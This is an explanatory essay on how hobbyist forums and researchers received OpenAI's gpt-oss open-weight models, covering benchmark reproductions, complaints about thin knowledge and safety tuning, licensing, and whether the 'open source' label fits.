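Gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified at high effort when it had the right tools and a harness that used harmony throughout. OpenAI had reported 60.7. At medium effort it scored 53.3, compared with OpenAI's 53.2. It also matched OpenAI's mathematics score with tools, within the margin of error. Eight months after the release, Mavrin knew of no earlier independent reproduction of these results.

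This is good evidence that OpenAI reported the smaller model's scores honestly. It doesn't rule out benchmaxxing, because test problems may have been in the training data, a risk with SWE-bench that Mavrin acknowledges. The model also needs particular, poorly documented tools to do well, so people who connected it to ordinary coding software were getting bad results, even if they were wrong about why.

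### A paper that ranked the models last

The most negative academic result also came from an unsuitable setup. *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (Bi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the two models with six other open-weight models on ten tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding, Chinese and summarising conversations. gpt-oss-20b averaged 67.7 and gpt-oss-120b averaged 64.8, the two lowest scores of the eight. Qwen3 235B had the highest, at 85.2. The smaller gpt-oss model's lead over the larger one attracted the most interest.

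The researchers normally limited responses to 2,000 tokens. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b uses more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on the AIME, so this limit can cut the model off before it answers. They also penalised repeated words, which is a handicap in code and algebra, where the same names recur. For factual questions, they set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 0.1, while OpenAI recommends 1. Their MMLU score for gpt-oss-120b was 66 per cent, but OpenAI reports 85.9 per cent even at low reasoning effort.

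The paper's numbers also conflict. In the main table, which averages the team's own results with published ones, the larger model scores two or three points below the smaller one on all ten tests. In the text, it is ahead on five of them, including coding, where its score is 87 per cent, compared with 71 in the table. Averaging can't easily explain why the order changes. The paper is therefore weak evidence that gpt-oss was worse than its rivals, and even weaker evidence that the smaller model was better than the larger one.

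### Synthetic data and thin knowledge

A better setup raised the models' coding scores but could not give them facts they had never learned. A Hugging Face user quoted by thezvi complained that gpt-oss-20b got 6.7 per cent on SimpleQA, while the only slightly larger Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 24B got between 10 and 12 per cent. The user added that most of gpt-oss-20b's correct answers were about science and academic subjects. Forum members reported similar gaps in knowledge of popular fiction.

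The most discussed explanation came from the software engineer Sean Goedecke, who compared gpt-oss to Microsoft's Phi models in *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5*. Phi is a series of small models trained on synthetic data and hand-picked textbooks. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the Phi work, had moved to OpenAI in late 2024. According to Goedecke, Phi models got excellent benchmark scores but then disappointed their users. Developers who generate their own training text can produce plenty of problems like those in the benchmarks. They can also leave out anything embarrassing, which matters for a company that can't withdraw a model after release.

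Goedecke presented this as a bet and had no inside knowledge. When the essay reached the forum (197 points, 30 comments), commenters mostly agreed, and the one who had tested gpt-oss-20b by hand had also suspected synthetic data because the model used tables so often. But ordinary web text, filtered heavily to keep mainly science and code, would also produce a model with little knowledge of films or songs. OpenAI said its data focused on science and code, but did not say how much of it another model had written.

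There is some evidence against the strongest version of the theory, that all the training data was synthetic. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* examines the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. Of about 200,000 tokens, only about 936 have embeddings small enough to suggest that they never appeared in training, and these are reserved markers and a few raw bytes. Training data of only tidy, textbook-style English would probably have left out many more tokens, but the actual data could still have been mostly synthetic.

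A model's limited knowledge matters less if it can look things up. On 12 August, members were discussing Jan v1, a model with only 4 billion parameters that reached 91 per cent on SimpleQA by searching the web (701, 155 comments). gpt-oss can also use a search tool. But the complaint was justified for members who wanted a private model with no outside connection.

### Safety training and active parameters

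Several commenters in the "publicity stunt" thread reportedly blamed safety tuning for the poor coding score and hoped that volunteers could repair the model with further training. The later Aider result counts strongly against this explanation. A new template raised the score by more than 20 points with OpenAI's weights unchanged, so safety tuning, which is in the weights, could not have been the main reason for the low score.

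Safety training may still have had a smaller effect. A model that uses part of its reasoning to check for rules has less left for the problem, and one that refuses a test question gets no marks. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals without reducing general ability, but that does not show whether adding them had reduced it. To find out, someone would need to compare the same model with and without safety training on ordinary tasks.

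Filtering the training data is a separate issue from refusals, because retraining a model to comply doesn't restore facts it never saw. When a version of gpt-oss-20b without refusals appeared (165, 57 comments), members reportedly asked what use it would be if the facts had never been in the data.

The small number of active parameters is another possible explanation, since a model that does less calculation per token might reason less well. gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1 billion parameters per token and R1 uses 37 billion, but the two were one point apart on Artificial Analysis' index, so any loss of general ability was small. Factual recall seems to depend more on total size. gpt-oss-120b has only 1.4 times as many active parameters as gpt-oss-20b but 5.6 times as many in total, and it answered 2.5 times as many SimpleQA questions correctly.

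The models did run fast on members' hardware. In "120B runs awesome on just 8GB VRAM!" (636, 81 comments), a user reported more than 25 tokens a second from gpt-oss-120b, with the experts in system memory and the rest on a modest graphics card. The model also needed fewer tokens than its rivals. Artificial Analysis counted 21 million tokens for its full set of tests, a quarter of what o4-mini used at the high setting.

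### After the fixes

Opinions of the models improved as the software improved. In the thread about the new Aider score, commenters reportedly praised the model's speed, its programming in JavaScript and C++, and how it followed instructions, including requests to stop making tables. That autumn, in a Hacker News discussion under a comment by lreeves, one user called gpt-oss-120b easily the best model for local hardware. The user thought people had missed this because faulty software had made the model impossible to judge properly for two or three weeks.

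Another user in that discussion gave gpt-oss-120b 50 multiple-choice questions on cloud computing, along with a system for looking up documents. It got 47 right and ChatGPT got 46, but it took over an hour on an old graphics card, while ChatGPT took six minutes. People still using the model by then probably liked it, so these comments are not evidence of what the forum as a whole thought. Months after the release, according to AI-Radar, a user was still asking why newer local models had not matched its speed and skill with tools.

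Goedecke predicted that within six months gpt-oss would be known for doing much better on benchmarks than in real use. For programming and tool use, that prediction looks too pessimistic. In April 2026, Mavrin still considered gpt-oss-20b the best balance of coding ability and efficiency among models for home machines, although Qwen 3.5 27B had a higher published SWE-bench score (72.4 per cent). Mavrin also warned that the advertised 16 GB of memory is too little for coding agents, which have to keep long records of their work.

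Artificial Analysis has changed its tests since 2025, so the original scores of 58 and 48 cannot be compared with current ones. Its page *gpt-oss-120b* now lists tasks with many steps, such as finding the cause of a server failure. In November 2026, the company ranked Inkling 2 Mini, a new open-weight model from the American company Thinking Machines, among the best for its number of active parameters, the measure on which gpt-oss had stood out. Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the current index.

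## What the release did to the forum's view of OpenAI

AI News recorded a launch-day joke that "ClosedAI" had become "SemiClosedAI". It was partly a compliment, mainly for the licence. Apache 2.0 lets companies sell products built on gpt-oss without publishing their changes, and it gives users rights to any OpenAI patents that the released work depends on. The weights also met the forum's demand for privacy. OpenAI says on its help page that it receives nothing people type into a copy on their own hardware unless they choose to share it.

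Others thought OpenAI deserved less credit, for reasons that had little to do with refusals or benchmark scores.

### Was it a publicity exercise?

"What, you don't like your new SOTA model?" (737, 123 comments) was a meme about OpenAI presenting gpt-oss as state of the art. Commenters reportedly argued that OpenAI had aimed the release at journalists and investors, who would not know how good the existing open models were. In the llama.cpp thread, someone reportedly asked whether the release was a real open source effort or public relations. Under "I FEEL SO SAFE! THANK YOU SO MUCH OPENAI!", people called the release marketing and expected interest to fade.

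The timing gives this theory some support. OpenAI launched GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss and, as AI News reported, replaced the older models in ChatGPT with it. One commenter reportedly saw the gpt-oss release as a sign that OpenAI was confident about GPT-5. If so, OpenAI gave away something close to o4-mini just when it no longer needed o4-mini to attract customers. In February, members had predicted that OpenAI would release something obsolete or second-rate, and gpt-oss was close to OpenAI's current models for only two days.

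But OpenAI put real work into the models. AI News cited an estimate from Twitter that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors. The same estimate gave 2.66 million hours for DeepSeek-R1, the model that had embarrassed OpenAI, on the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. By these figures, the two models took about the same amount of computing. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, training gpt-oss-120b would have cost about $4 million, a small sum for OpenAI, not counting staff or failed experiments.

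In *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), OpenAI described its motive as a wish "to democratize access to powerful AI and support broad innovation". It could also have wanted good publicity, and nobody on the forum had evidence to tell the two motives apart. The motive hardly matters to someone who has already downloaded the model, because OpenAI can't take it back if its priorities change. It matters more for whether OpenAI will release another open-weight model.

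### The words "open source"

The letters "oss" usually stand for open source software. "LEAK: How OpenAI came up with the new models name" (378, 21 comments) made fun of their use in the models' name. According to AI News, commenters doubted that OpenAI had published the dataset and training code, and complained that AI companies often call models "open source" when they are merely free to download.

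The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open source software, also defines open source AI. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, and the developer must publish enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The same requirements apply if the developer calls only the weights open source.

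| What the definition requires | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|
| The model's parameters | The weights of both models, under Apache 2.0 |
| The code that runs the model | Reference code and the harmony library |
| The code that trained the model and processed its data | Nothing |
| A complete description of the training data, including where it came from and how the developer selected and filtered it | A short, general description |

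gpt-oss fails on the last two rows, so the commenters were right about the name. Anyone who insisted on the entire dataset would be asking for more than the definition does, however. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, a developer may hold back data that it can't legally share, such as medical records, if it describes that data in detail. The initiative wants medical AI, for instance, to be able to qualify.

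A proper description of the data would have settled much of the forum's argument about synthetic data.

OpenAI has been inconsistent about whether to call the models open source. In its model card, it calls them "open-weight". On its help page, it responds to the question "Are these models 'open source'?" without saying yes or no, explaining that it uses "open models" or "open-weight" to mean that the weights are publicly available. Yet in April 2026, OpenAI still described gpt-oss-20b on its Hugging Face page as an "open-source language model".

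The forum's favourite Chinese models don't count as open source either. In a 2026 Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert classed Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM as open-weight. His examples of open source models, which come with data and code, included OLMo from the research institute Ai2 and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. Volunteers who tested the Open Source Initiative's definition also found that OLMo and Pythia met it, while Llama 2 and Mixtral did not, though the initiative does not certify models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of the sixteen notable open releases it covers came with the data information the definition requires.

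The complaint is a fair criticism of the name, but it isn't a reason to prefer Qwen. Alibaba didn't use "oss" in Qwen's name, but it withheld the same things.

### The usage policy

Some people in the llama.cpp thread reportedly worried that OpenAI would attach a "responsible use" policy to the licence, and that it might restrict what they could do or change later. OpenAI did attach a *USAGE POLICY*, with the same wording for gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but it is only two sentences long. In the first, OpenAI says it wants people to use its tools safely, responsibly and democratically, while "maximizing your control over how you use them". In the second, which contains the only obligation, users "agree to comply with all applicable law."

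Requiring people to obey the law adds very little, since they have to obey it anyway. The policy has no list of banned subjects or industries and no clause that lets OpenAI change the terms. Apache 2.0 also grants rights that are irrevocable for anyone who follows its conditions. OpenAI could attach stricter terms to a future model, but it would have trouble imposing them on people who already have this one.

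A strict reader could still object that someone who breaks a law while using gpt-oss might also be breaking an agreement with OpenAI. In a country that restricts political speech, "applicable law" could prohibit an essay that would be legal elsewhere. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires that users be free to use a system for any purpose, without such a condition. Hobbyists writing stories or code at home face almost no practical risk.

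The licence and usage policy for gpt-oss are much less restrictive than the model itself. The model may refuse to write an erotic story, but neither document forbids users from retraining it until it complies or from publishing the result, and volunteers did both within a week. Members disliked behaviour that was trained into the weights, which OpenAI had given everyone permission to change.

### Qwen, Anthropic and xAI

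On 6 August, almost immediately after the gpt-oss release, Alibaba released two new versions of Qwen3-4B, one for reasoning and one for ordinary instructions. The thread about the reasoning version (883, 98 comments) scored below OpenAI's announcement but well above most other threads about gpt-oss. The model has 4 billion parameters and takes up about 2 GB at four bits per parameter, so it fits on machines that cannot hold gpt-oss-20b. Commenters were impressed by its score of 71.2 on BFCL-v3, a test of whether a model calls outside tools correctly, and asked for a direct comparison with gpt-oss-20b.

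Another thread's title, "Qwen isn't stopping !! (And trolling sama lol)" (506, 46 comments), refers to Altman by his username. Commenters reportedly admired how often Alibaba released models. In "Just when you thought Qwen was done..." (336, 75 comments), one person wanted a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model paired with a 1.7-billion-parameter one for speculative decoding, in which the small model proposes several tokens at a time and the large one checks them together. This person expected the pair to beat gpt-oss-120b at a similar speed. Alibaba had not released that coding model, so they were comparing gpt-oss-120b with a model they only hoped for, but the comment does show how much goodwill Alibaba had built up.

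Some members reportedly wondered what Alibaba gained by giving so much away, and one thought it was releasing the different sizes one at a time to stay in the news. But a steady supply of models is useful to the forum whatever Alibaba's motives, and OpenAI had made one release in six years. At least one commenter in the "trolling sama" thread reportedly saw nothing wrong with gpt-oss.

OpenAI looked better when compared with Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called open source a "red herring" on the Big Technology Podcast, and a thread attacking the remark had a score of 390 and 203 comments on the day gpt-oss came out. Commenters reportedly replied that access to powerful models was the real bottleneck. Some added that Anthropic ran its own models inefficiently and so was in no position to dismiss open source. Others reportedly thought worse of Anthropic than of OpenAI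 on this issue. Anthropic sold Claude only as a hosted service, so OpenAI needed just one downloadable model to be more open, but a week earlier it had no current language model that people could download.

The forum's reaction to Grok 2 suggests that members would not have welcomed just any open weights. When Elon Musk said his company xAI would release the model the following week (420, 175 comments), commenters reportedly dismissed it as larger and much weaker than the open models they already had. By contrast, gpt-oss-120b was close to DeepSeek's current model on Artificial Analysis' index and small enough to run on a desktop, so even people who suspected a publicity stunt had a reason to download it.

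### Opinion after the first week

By 12 August some of the discussion had become more practical. AI News recorded a thread in which a team had tested more than 30 models on new software repair tasks (327, 90 comments). Commenters asked the team to add gpt-oss-120b, and one listed it with GLM-4.5-Air as a model for a desktop computer. The requests suggest that these commenters still thought the model was worth testing.

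In the thread about the corrected Aider score, some users reportedly saw no sign of censorship and found gpt-oss-120b less sloppy than certain Chinese models. Their view contrasts sharply with the description "safetymaxxed", but they were largely praising the model for science and programming, where users would seldom get a refusal. People who had wanted fiction had less reason to open a thread about a coding benchmark.

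So opinion softened in at least part of the forum within a week, but it is much harder to tell whether it kept softening. The Hacker News and AI-Radar users mentioned earlier still valued gpt-oss-120b months later, but they are too few to show whether the forum came to recommend it for daily use.

Many people, not necessarily forum members, were using gpt-oss. In April 2026, OpenAI's Hugging Face page showed 7.35 million downloads for gpt-oss-20b, more than for any version of Whisper listed there, and 4.34 million for gpt-oss-120b. These counts include downloads by companies' servers, which may fetch the same model many times, so they are a poor guide to what hobbyists preferred.

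gpt-oss-120b also became a yardstick for hardware. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* presented measurements of Jalapeño, the company's own chip for running models, with gpt-oss-120b as a test model. An open-weight model suits this purpose because anyone can run the same file on a competing chip. The choice is evidence of the model's standing in industry a year after release, and has no bearing on what r/LocalLLaMA thought of it.

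### No second general model

OpenAI does not appear to have released another general open-weight language model since gpt-oss. In August 2026, OpenAI's help page listed only gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of content classifiers from October 2025. The releases OpenAI listed between 9 July and 4 November 2026 include GPT-5.6, several versions of GPT-6, and image and voice products, but no open-weight language model.

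OpenAI continued some open-weight work. It published circuit-sparsity, a small model with 0.4 billion parameters, and in March 2026 it added ready-made policies for protecting teenagers to gpt-oss-safeguard. These are useful to researchers and to people who run online services, but they do little for a forum member who wants a better model to talk to or write code with.

It is unclear how the forum took the lack of a successor. OpenAI may have wanted the publicity of a single release, as one theory holds, but the lack of a successor fits equally well with the company having meant what it said in August 2025 and then found other uses for its staff and computers. Members who had compared how often OpenAI and Alibaba released models would have had no reason to change their minds.

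### American and Chinese open models since

Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models has gpt-oss as its only American entry for 2025, and the first since Meta's Llama 3.1 in July 2024. The next four entries, from February to August 2026, are three GLM models and Kimi K3, all Chinese. Mozilla found that in August 2026, eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models, had open weights, and seven of those eight were from Chinese developers.

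American developers have since narrowed the gap in quality. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each leading open model's score on an Artificial Analysis index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model was Amazon's Ergo, two days old, with a score of 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. By this measure, the American leader was about three months behind the Chinese one.

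Neither company was competing for quite the niche that gpt-oss had filled. Ergo has about a trillion parameters, which would need about 500 GB even at four bits each, roughly eight times as much as gpt-oss-120b. Very few members could therefore load it at home.
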